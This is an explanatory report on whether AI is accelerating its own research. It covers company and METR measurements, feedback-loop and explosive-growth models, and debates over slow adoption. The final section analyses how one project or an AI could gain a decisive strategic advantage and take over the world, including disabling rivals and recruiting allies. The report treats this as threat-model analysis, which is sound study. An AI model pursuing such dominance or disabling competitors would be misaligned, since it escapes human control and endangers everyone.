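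At the start of 2025, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic's engineers approved for use. By May 2026 it wrote over 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to a later Anthropic report that Chan and colleagues cite. This share is probably more informative than the share of code, because engineers who have to check everything can delegate only as much as they have time to read. But it doesn't show how important the delegated work was.

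Anthropic also tests its models on parts of the research process, including a test in which the model has to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that these numbers depend heavily on how inefficient the starting program was, so they don't mean that real training runs could become 52 times faster.

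The results on judgement are more mixed. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. Another AI, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But at 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A researcher who doesn't know which kind of moment they are in would often do worse by following the AI.

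OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, mostly measures how much AI its researchers use. In mid-August, AI agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. Before June, they ran for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher was using over $600 of AI a day in mid-August, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Willison (2026), describing OpenAI's chart, puts the figure at around $150 in early July and guesses that it rose so steeply because staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

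These figures measure input, since an agent's eight hours of failed work also add a workday to the total. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI had also acquired much more computing power. Agents succeeded more often than in January, though people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what agents did. OpenAI thinks AI is meaningfully speeding up its research, but expects overall progress to rise by less than these figures.

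### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Anthropic calls the eightfold increase in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Writing code is only part of research, since researchers also have to choose problems, design experiments and interpret results. AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing, and people ask it for work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic did not gain four years of progress, because nobody would have spent four years on them. Anthropic also reports that human review of code has become a new bottleneck now that coding is faster.

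Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much research the extra code might represent. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model, their output then rises by the square root of the increase in code:

√8 ≈ 2.8

This result depends little on how easily code can replace other research work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved most of their time away from coding, so AI must have made coding about 23 times faster to produce eight times as much code, and researchers' output rises 2.75-fold. If code is a good substitute, they will have spent more time coding, so a speed-up of about five times is enough, and their output rises 2.9-fold.

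Research also needs computing power, which AI coding does not increase. Kwa uses a rough formula in which research speed is proportional to researchers' output raised to the power of 0.55. With computing power unchanged, research would go about 1.8 times as fast. If half of the extra code is padding, the estimate falls to about 1.5 times. Kwa notes that some colleagues disagree with the assumptions, and that the estimate would be higher if AI also helped with work other than coding.

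Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them can also be unreliable. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that used an earlier staff survey and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed. In a METR trial in early 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

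A randomised trial avoids this problem, but researchers can no longer easily run one. METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of developers in a later trial held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Those are probably the tasks where AI helps most, so the trial probably underestimates the gain.

Even a perfect survey of researchers' productivity would leave the speed of research uncertain, because estimates differ on how much productivity must rise to double overall progress. Under Kwa's formula, researchers must become about 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses five times. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, which Redwood Research takes to mean about 40 times and finds hard to believe.

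### Are the models improving faster?

Another approach is to look at the models themselves rather than at how researchers work. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. According to Epoch AI, the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies introduced reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. AI was doing little AI research then, so a faster rise in the index is weak evidence of a feedback loop unless other explanations can be ruled out.

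Another break appeared in 2026, at least for Anthropic, which calculates its own version of the index. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives two of the company's estimates, which differ in where the break starts. If the faster trend begins with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it begins with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. The larger estimate relies heavily on Mythos Preview, which arrived two months later.

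The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. For models from all developers, the figure is 1.4. The gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tailor their models more closely to the tests.

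METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone makes Anthropic's progress roughly 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast, close to Kwa's figure. The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates involve a lot of guesswork.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where RSI means recursive self-improvement, reports that METR also saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

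Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July 2026 models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the threshold.

### How strong the feedback has to be

AI can double the pace of research without starting an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating if a company stopped adding staff and chips. They follow an improvement round the loop. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which adds to research effort, which produces better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, and multiplying them gives the strength of the loop. Acceleration sustains itself if:

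returns to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

Because the terms multiply, a low value for any one of them weakens the whole loop. If the product is below 1, AI still helps, but progress will eventually slow unless the company keeps adding people or computing power.

Cunningham and colleagues have estimates for two of the three terms:

- **Returns to research.** This is r. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so r is 1.
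- **Effect of algorithms on capability.** Epoch's data imply that doubling the computation used for training raises a model's index score by about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. In the units of their formula, this term is 6.5.

The remaining term therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means one more point on the index must raise research effort by more than about 15%. At 15% a point, a 1% improvement in algorithms adds 0.065 points and so raises research effort by about 1%. When r is 1, that is just enough to offset the greater difficulty of finding the next improvement.

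Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual effect starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff had by then reported a fourfold gain, or about 9% per point, compounded. The loop was therefore a little over half as strong as it needed to be. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required research productivity to rise nearly twelvefold.

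Both numbers are uncertain. The 15% depends heavily on how quickly algorithms have been improving, for which Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates. The table changes only this rate and keeps their other assumptions.

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

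The tenfold estimate covers all software improvements, including those made after the main training run. If it is right, a gain of 9% per point is already enough. But research effort may also be growing faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

The 9% is probably too high as an average. It relies on the staff survey, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely to be an overestimate, and it treats researchers' output as the whole of research effort. If research as a whole had become only 1.8 times as fast, as in Kwa's calculation, each point would have been worth about 4%. The estimate also mixes two models, since the survey asked about Mythos Preview and the 16-point gap is for Opus 4.8.

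But an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. Suppose the first eight points raised productivity by 20% in total, and the last eight provided the rest of a fourfold gain. Each later point would then have raised productivity by roughly as much as the threshold requires. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

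In a METR note, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their method seems more useful for tracking the loop over time than for showing that it is still too weak. Tadepalli's simulations are about as inconclusive, with 49% of draws producing an explosion.

### Better at AI research, but not at everything else

The calculation treats AI capability as a single number. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a version with two numbers, one for a narrow capability to improve algorithms and one for a broad capability to do other valuable work. Only the narrow capability feeds back into the loop. AI could therefore improve much faster at optimising AI than at running a company or designing a clinical trial. They consider this more likely in the near future than a general acceleration. Progress in mathematics and programming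 might also accelerate.

Even algorithmic progress could stall if AI can make only some kinds of improvement. Suppose a training run spends half its computation on each of two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI eliminated all the computation in that process, the run would still need half as much as before, so efficiency would double and then stop rising. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts".

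Tests of research judgement give some support to this picture. In TasteVal, the benchmark for choosing experiments, the best model used computing power more efficiently than the human experts. Jaffe and Sherburn found that this kind of efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025, when it began to grow much faster. If the faster growth continues and applies to real AI research, an explosion would be considerably more likely. In one existing forecasting model, the probability that better experimental judgement alone would be enough to cause an explosion rises from 51% to 88%. But TasteVal gives the AI a problem to solve and a score to maximise.

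AI does much worse when it has to come up with the research idea. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared over 90,000 proposals from six language models with the work of human researchers in four fields. The models reached about 18% of the human level at matching the ideas that researchers pursued. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to those that matched no human paper, which suggests that the low score does not reflect good ideas that people had missed.

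Models also have trouble judging other people's ideas. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between paired proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5's choices matched those of experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing.

High scores on the capabilities index don't guarantee good work either. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. One organisation's work is a small sample, but the tasks were jobs Epoch needed done rather than exercises written for a benchmark.

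These weaknesses may not last. In a November update for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities AI needs for this kind of research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. A narrow acceleration could also become a broad one if, for example, an AI that was only trying to raise benchmark scores discovered how to learn a new job from very little experience.

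### The data that would help

Much of the uncertainty comes from numbers that AI companies could measure. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish several:

| What is uncertain | What companies could publish |
|---|---|
| How fast algorithms are improving | The computation used to train models since 2024 |
| How fast research effort is growing | Spending on researchers, data, experiments and running AI for research, with changes over time |
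| How much a better model speeds up research | Trials that compare researchers using models of different capability, and the share of technical advances that AI produced |
| Whether computing power is a bottleneck | Results from teams given different amounts of staff and computing power at random |

The last of these would be expensive, though using AI agents instead of extra staff would make it cheaper. Companies could also ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both, which would cost even less.

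Some of this information would also help competitors, and Anthropic gave this reason for removing evidence from METR's assessment. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider requiring companies to report standard measures to governments and outside auditors, who could examine figures the companies would not publish. OpenAI says the law should require companies to track their progress towards self-improving AI in public.

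## From faster AI research to a changed economy

Building a power station or taking a drug through clinical trials requires more than better AI software. Some forecasters still expect advances in software to change the physical world quickly. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes one such forecast, which holds that robotics might take longer and regulation could slow AI down in medicine and law, but that automating AI research would be enough because millions of automated researchers would solve the remaining problems. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, calls this almost the default story of AI progress and disputes it.

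### Software, chips and factories

Forethought describes three feedback loops in AI development. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training data. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the semiconductor industry's research and design work, so the same factories produce better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips, doing all the work from mining raw materials to building factories.

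| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it sustains acceleration alone | Room to multiply effective computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model (about three months) | About 50% | 10¹² |
| Chip technology | Refitting factories and printing new chips (many months) | About 65% | 10⁶ |
| Chip production | Building new factories (years) | About 80% | 10⁵ with energy captured on Earth |

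(Effective computing power counts a doubling of software efficiency the same as a doubling of the number of chips.)

The slower loops are more likely to accelerate. For software, r is probably close to 1, so the odds of acceleration are about even. In chip technology, each doubling of research effort has historically led to about five doublings of the computing power that a dollar buys. Forethought expects a lower figure when only the intellectual work grows and chips get closer to physical limits, but still thinks it will probably exceed 1. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so any improvement in their design makes the loop accelerate unless raw materials become too hard to extract. Forethought puts the odds of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% with chip production included. It calls these numbers very rough,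 and they leave out regulation and war.

AI companies will probably automate software research first, because they can watch their own staff do it and generate their own training data. Chip-making is likely to be harder to automate, because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at other companies and the experiments happen in the physical world. Building factories also requires advanced robots, which have been slow to develop.

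Forethought considers three scenarios fairly plausible:

- **Gradual.** Neither software nor chip technology accelerates without more factories. AI progress starts at roughly the pace of 2020–2024 and speeds up as robots expand the industry, until effective computing power doubles every few months or less.
- **Bumpy.** Software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst and then slows down. Further acceleration has to wait for chips and factories.
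- **Rapid.** Software improves at least a millionfold within months. The resulting AI shortens the delays in the other two loops before the gains from software run out.

If a software explosion failed, a later one could therefore still happen. In the first two scenarios, AI far beyond human ability arrives only after a long industrial expansion. Forethought notes that few people have thought about what to do in that case.

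The rapid scenario depends on AI making factory-building much faster. Forethought argues that physical production can be extremely quick because fruit flies, brains included, can double their numbers in days. It acknowledges that a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary software as a chip can. Flies also start with fruit, which already contains most of the complex molecules they need, whereas a chip factory needs thousands of specialised inputs that other factories must make first. The comparison shows that fast replication is physically possible, but it provides little evidence of how soon an industry could achieve it.

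### When output pays for research

A larger economy can also afford more research, and the three loops leave most of this effect out. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models both technological and economic feedback. Technological feedback occurs between research sectors. For example, better chips let software researchers run more experiments, and better software helps to design chips. In economic feedback, higher output pays for more chips, which do more research and produce more output. In the model, growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

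A simplified version of their condition follows what happens when an economy adds 1% to everything that investment can buy, such as chips, robots and other machinery:

direct percentage gain in output + percentage gain through better technology > 1

If machines' share of production and the contribution from better technology add up to more than 1, output grows by a larger percentage than the stock of machines did, so the next 1% increase in machines is easier to afford. Today the sum is below 1, because people do most of the work and investment does not produce more people. Automation moves tasks from people to machines. Suppose machines account for 40% of production. If AI takes over 13% of what people do, the machines' share rises to about 48%, and better technology has to contribute the other 0.52 for the sum to reach 1.

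Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and they explain why in a column, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Much of the effect comes from research on computer hardware, where ideas have become harder to find only slowly. Suppose AI does 13% of the tasks in chip research and the number of AI workers doubles. Research effort then rises by only about 9%. But if each doubling of effort still brings five doublings of performance, the same money eventually buys 57% more computing power. Automating a task in hardware research therefore contributes about ten times as much toward explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods. Automating 8% of all tasks would double the economy's long-run growth.

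In their best-known simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector. Output becomes infinite in the equations within six years, and growth would be extremely fast well before then.

The result depends most on how easily one task can substitute for another. Davidson and colleagues assume an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between tasks done by AI and tasks done by people, so plenty of one can always make up for a shortage of the other. Suppose AI can do 13% of the tasks in an economy, people move to the other 87%, and technology otherwise stays the same. With an elasticity of 1, a thousand AI workers for every person multiply output by 3.6, a million multiply it by 8.9, and adding more would keep raising it without limit. With an elasticity of 0.5, output can't rise by more than about 32%, however many AI workers there are.

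Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks matter. Citing work by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, they use the term "endogenous dampening" for the way each additional AI worker adds less as AI workers become abundant. They also show that growth can still explode if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling on output is 4 times the starting level when AI can do half of all tasks, and 100 times when it can do 90%. Each halving of the share of tasks left to humans quadruples the ceiling. But someone has to make AI capable of those tasks. The six-year simulation also leaves out the bottlenecks.

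The simulation also starts with software research fully automated, well beyond the roughly one quarter that AI did with only high-level supervision at Anthropic in August 2026. The calculation assumes that returns to research from past decades will hold in an economy changing many times faster, and that the world can build chips as quickly as it can pay for them. If the economy were only just past the threshold, output could take many decades to explode. Davidson and colleagues describe their finding as a claim about what is possible. Cunningham and colleagues write that the condition for acceleration still needs to be measured with economic feedback included.

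### Ten thousand years of faster growth

Economists who take explosive growth seriously often start with the distant past. In 1993 Michael Kremer showed that for most of human history, the larger the world's population was, the faster it grew. He attributed this to the same feedback loop of people, ideas and food that Forethought compares to an intelligence explosion.

Kremer also found a natural experiment. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from one another. If larger populations invent more, the largest region should have advanced furthest by the time ships reconnected them around 1500, and the smallest should have advanced least. That is roughly what happened. The regions differed in many other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best, but it does not depend on guesses about the population in 5000 BC.

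Hanson fitted the same history with a few long eras of steady growth and abrupt changes between them. In his estimates, the economy doubled about every 225,000 years when people lived by foraging, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Growth was therefore about 250 times as fast under farming as under foraging, and about 60 times as fast under industry as under farming. Another change of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. But two transitions are a very small sample for predicting a third, and we can't tell from the pattern what would cause it or when it would happen.

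The obvious objection is that growth stopped accelerating. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years. Electricity, the car and the computer all arrived in that period without producing a lasting acceleration.

Davidson argues that smaller families broke Kremer's loop, because extra output no longer led to population growth. Growth theory predicts roughly the steady growth that followed. AI could restore the feedback. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) summarises Davidson's argument as a new loop in which more ideas lead to more AI systems, which produce more ideas. Building an AI worker also takes much less time than raising a child.

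Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, made the same point more generally in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). Standard models of research-driven growth tend to produce explosive growth, which they define as growth about ten times as fast as today's, whenever an economy can turn its output into more labour. They found that this could happen even without new ideas. For example, suppose a robot worker costs $100,000 and produces $60,000 a year after maintenance. If the owners spend half of that on more robots, the workforce grows by 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but that nobody had grounds for high confidence.

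Economic growth sped up when more output could produce more workers, and it stopped speeding up when that ended. This history supports the mechanism better than it supports the forecast that AI will speed up growth again, because AI restores that feedback loop only if it can replace people in nearly everything. A technology that only helped people might leave growth on its steady trend, as the computer did.

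### Adoption over decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to follow that trend for some time. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses "normal" to include important technologies such as electricity and the internet. They treat inventing a new AI method, developing products that use it, and deciding to adopt those products as separate stages, each with its own speed limits, and they expect the large economic effects to take decades. They reject fast takeoff and consider the usual concept of "superintelligence" incoherent.

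Kapoor and Narayanan restated the argument in May 2026 in their newsletter, which has the same name. Companies have to build products, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators before a new capability affects the economy. Narayanan often uses ChatGPT to illustrate the delay. In a conversation reported by O'Reilly, he said that fewer than 1% of its free users and 7% of its paying users had been using its reasoning models on a given day. This example is weaker than it looks, because a company can switch its users to a better model overnight by changing the default. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank add that generative AI was widely used but accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. That is stronger evidence of a delay, though the share has surely risen since.

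In the O'Reilly conversation, Narayanan said that AI improving itself would be no exception to slow diffusion. He was more cautious in July 2026, in a talk to machine-learning researchers titled *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026). He said the framework was correct "unless and until" there was some discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He still argued that no milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

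Narayanan gave his reasons in September, in response to Anthropic's figures on how much research AI now does:

- Many software companies already have AI write nearly all their code. They release updates somewhat faster, but it is unclear how much better off their users are, and the companies still need engineers.
- Individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed down by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and so has similar ideas.
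- AI can take over any task that people understand well enough to specify. People would keep the work between those tasks, which is hard to describe but essential, and would still limit the pace.

Even AI that did improve itself, he added, would meet bottlenecks outside the laboratory.

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which is some evidence against the first two points. The estimate is based on results, not just how much code people wrote, although benchmark scores can rise faster than usefulness. A twofold acceleration does not show how far automation can go, so the third point remains open.

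Adoption may also be quicker this time, partly because AI needs fewer new wires and buildings in the workplace than electricity did. In a February speech (Federal Reserve, 2026), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said AI might spread much faster than earlier general-purpose technologies, and reported that 17% of businesses were using it in December 2025. The economist Alex Imas had previously found that productivity gains measured in individual studies were not appearing in national statistics. Imas's March 2026 update to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* reported signs of them in newly revised American data. Both findings are far short of explosive growth and would fit a normal technology that was spreading quickly.

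The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the economic side of the argument. Growth has been average, American unemployment is low, and employment and wages have risen even for radiologists, who once seemed easy to replace. But Thompson asks what follows if the essay is wrong about self-improvement, and worries more about new dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a company first, so they rely on better defences instead. *AI is not normal technology*, a May 2026 reply, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, which may be so but does not make the essay false.

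The record of past adoption is good evidence about how hospitals and law firms will adopt AI, but much weaker evidence about the software loop, where the company that builds the AI is also its first user, can change its own procedures, and needs no regulator's approval to try a new algorithm. The record also comes from tools that people had to learn to use. Employers would not need to redesign a job around AI that could do the whole job, and new companies could use such AI from the start. Most AI still requires that redesign, however.

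### Would the rest of the economy come first?

Erdil and Besiroglu agree that growth could become explosive, but they think an intelligence explosion, the usual route, is implausible. In 2025 they expected AI to make the economy double every year or two, but did not expect sufficiently capable AI until 2045 or later. By 2025 they had also founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they had a commercial interest in the broad automation they argued for.

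Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil think most of AI's value will come from doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy, with research as only one of them. *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress* (2025) applies this to medicine. They argue that the main obstacle to medical progress is the size of the world economy, which lacks the infrastructure for transformative new treatments. A brilliant doctor in 1800, for example, could not have built an MRI scanner, because it needs superconducting wire, liquid helium, computers and a reliable supply of electricity. On this view, a million AI biologists in a data centre would be in a similar position, and AI would do more for medicine by making everything else cheaper and more plentiful than through the uses people often propose, such as designing proteins or finding the causes of disease.

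Mowshowitz replied in *You Better Mechanize* that he strongly disagreed with many of Erdil and Besiroglu's beliefs, though he found many excellent points. Their medical example is convincing for medicine, but their argument is harder to make for AI research, because its main physical needs are chips and electricity, and the companies already have a great deal of both. If those are enough, software could accelerate first and the resulting AI could then do the ordinary jobs. If the need for near-full-size experiments holds software back, AI research would need a bigger economy to supply more chips, and Erdil and Besiroglu's order of events becomes more likely.

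The two routes can also reinforce each other. In the model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, automating ordinary production raises output, which funds research. The 2045 date looks late after the progress of 2025 and 2026, but their argument about the order of events does not depend on it.

### Years of progress in one year

These views can be compared using Cotra's measure of takeoff, the number of years of progress at the old pace that a field makes in one calendar year. METR currently estimates this figure at about two for AI software at Anthropic. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) give a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one. Forethought thinks the highest conceivable figure is about 100, at which effective computing power would double roughly every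 day.

Other fields would lag behind, and the more physical their research, the further they would lag. The table illustrates this with assumed shares of physical work. On both paths, AI makes thinking and computer work a hundred times as fast. Experiments, construction and trials take as long as before on the slow path, but on the fast path robots, extra laboratories and better simulations make them ten times as fast.

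| Field | Share of research time in physical steps | Slow path: old-pace years per year | Fast path: old-pace years per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI software | 5% | 17 | 69 |
| Chip technology | 30% | 3.3 | 27 |
| Batteries | 50% | 2.0 | 18 |
| Medicine | 80% | 1.2 | 12 |

On the slow path, making the AI smarter or running more copies of it would barely change the last two rows. Medicine would stay below 1.25 even if thinking took no time at all. One year could therefore bring nearly two decades of progress in AI and about three extra months of progress in medicine.

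Opinion about AI's effect on the whole economy is similarly divided. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to American output over ten years, with forecasters who think world output could grow by more than 30% a year. If ordinary growth is 3% a year, Acemoglu's figure amounts to a few extra weeks of growth each year. Growth of 30% would fit about nine years of ordinary growth into one, and an economy that doubled every year would fit in about 23.

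Cotra's fast view, in which physical technology advances by centuries each year, is much faster than the fast path in the table. Even for batteries to advance by one century in a year, the physical steps would have to go a hundred times as fast too, or AI would have to need far fewer of them. A good enough theory of materials might let AI skip most of the failed prototypes. AI already gets more from each experiment in software, but nobody has yet shown how much the same skill would help with a battery that has to survive ten years of use.

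## When one actor could pull ahead of all others

If technology advanced by a century every year, a three-month lead would be worth as much as a 25-year lead used to be. The company or country that held it might have a decisive strategic advantage and be able to take over the world. Today, a lead of a few months in AI doesn't give anyone that kind of power.

### Bostrom's frontrunner

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) compared the length of a takeoff with the usual gap between rival projects. He looked at six technologies that both the United States and the Soviet Union considered strategically important. The slower country got the fission bomb 49 months after the faster one. The gap was 36 months for the fusion bomb, four each for satellite launches and intercontinental missiles, one for human spaceflight, and 60 for missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads.

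Leads between serious rivals range from about a month to five years. If a takeoff lasted only days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly finish before the second one started. If it lasted decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time. A takeoff of months or a few years could have either outcome.

One project could pull far ahead even if two takeoffs overlap. In Bostrom's example, a project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to the "crossover", the point at which the AI drives most of its own improvement, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A rival follows the same path six months behind. The leader reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before the rival reaches the crossover, and could use that time to disable the competition.

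Bostrom expected copying to reduce a leader's advantage, but he thought a follower that fell too far behind might be unable to use what it copied. A project run by AI would also have few employees for competitors to hire or bribe.

The six cases come from a single rivalry, and none of the leads produced a singleton. America had the only atomic bombs for four years. Pimpale writes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that some senior officers wanted a preventive war while the Soviet Union was still weak, but Eisenhower balked at the number of deaths. Such a war might not have worked anyway. A commenter on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) points out that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany.

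### What three months are worth

Suppose two projects follow the same path, one some months behind the other. The follower is now where the leader was that many months ago, so:

follower's level ÷ leader's level = 2^(−lead ÷ doubling time)

| The level doubles every | Follower three months behind | Follower six months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 84% (1/1.19) | 71% |
| 3 months | 50% | 25% |
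| 1 month | 12.5% (1/8) | 1.6% |

The lead in time is the same in every row of a column. Faster progress turns a small difference in level into a large one, even if that lead doesn't grow.

A project with eight times better software can run about eight times as many AI workers on the same chips, but that doesn't give it eight times as much power. A rival with eight times as many chips could run just as many workers, and better software doesn't come with extra factories, missiles or power stations, which take time to build.

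In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7*, Christiano considered a project with a budget of a billion dollars. If AI made it 10,000 times as productive, it would produce about $10 trillion a year, roughly an eighth of world output at the time. A thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. Christiano thought governments were more likely to confiscate such a company's assets than the company was to seize theirs. He allowed for an exception if the relative importance of different resources changed abruptly. For example, if AI research suddenly became the main source of power, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might hold 90% of what mattered.

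A small technical lead can also be enough when one success decides the contest. A defender who fixes 99 of a network's 100 flaws can still lose the network through the last one. Chan and colleagues cite cyberspace as one area where a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one.

Another commenter on *Superintelligence 7* cites Cortés and Pizarro, who each overthrew an empire with a few hundred Spaniards. Others reply that disease and large numbers of local allies helped the Spaniards. That weakens the case that technology alone was enough, but an AI could also look for allies.

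### Dominance after a slow takeoff

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, later one of the writers of *AI 2027*, argued that one project could dominate even if takeoff was gradual. He assumed that AI would transform the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times as fast:

1. In the industrial era, a 30-year lead in technology was sometimes enough to defeat everybody else. The Germany of 1939, for example, could probably have beaten the whole world of 1910.
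2. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between three years and about four months is worth as much as 30 years were.
3. Leads of that length are common between technology projects.
4. A project could maintain its lead for a few years by keeping its own discoveries secret while using everything that others published.

Kokotajlo put the chance that some project would be able to take over the world at 30% or more. The project could do this without inventing more than everyone else combined, because it would have public discoveries plus its own secrets, which each rival would lack. Critics replied that companies benefit from one another's secrets by trading. A project that refused to trade would have to do without other companies' products, and might run out of money while the rest of the economy boomed.

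Kokotajlo later found a different mistake in the fourth step. Suppose the leader has 90 secret ideas and its rivals discover 30 a year, so they need three years to catch up. If AI makes everyone ten times as fast, the rivals discover 300 a year and catch up in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 900 secret ideas. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a speed-up would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century.

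The correction matters most when progress comes from public research or the whole economy, and much less when the leader's own unpublished work causes the speed-up, as it would in a software intelligence explosion inside one company. Kokotajlo still thought a company that did 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

His first step is also hard to check, since no army has ever fought the world of 30 years earlier, but it gives a rough sense of scale. If all technology were advancing only twice as fast as before, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic's models, a decisive lead would still have to be about 15 years.

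### Outgrowing everyone else

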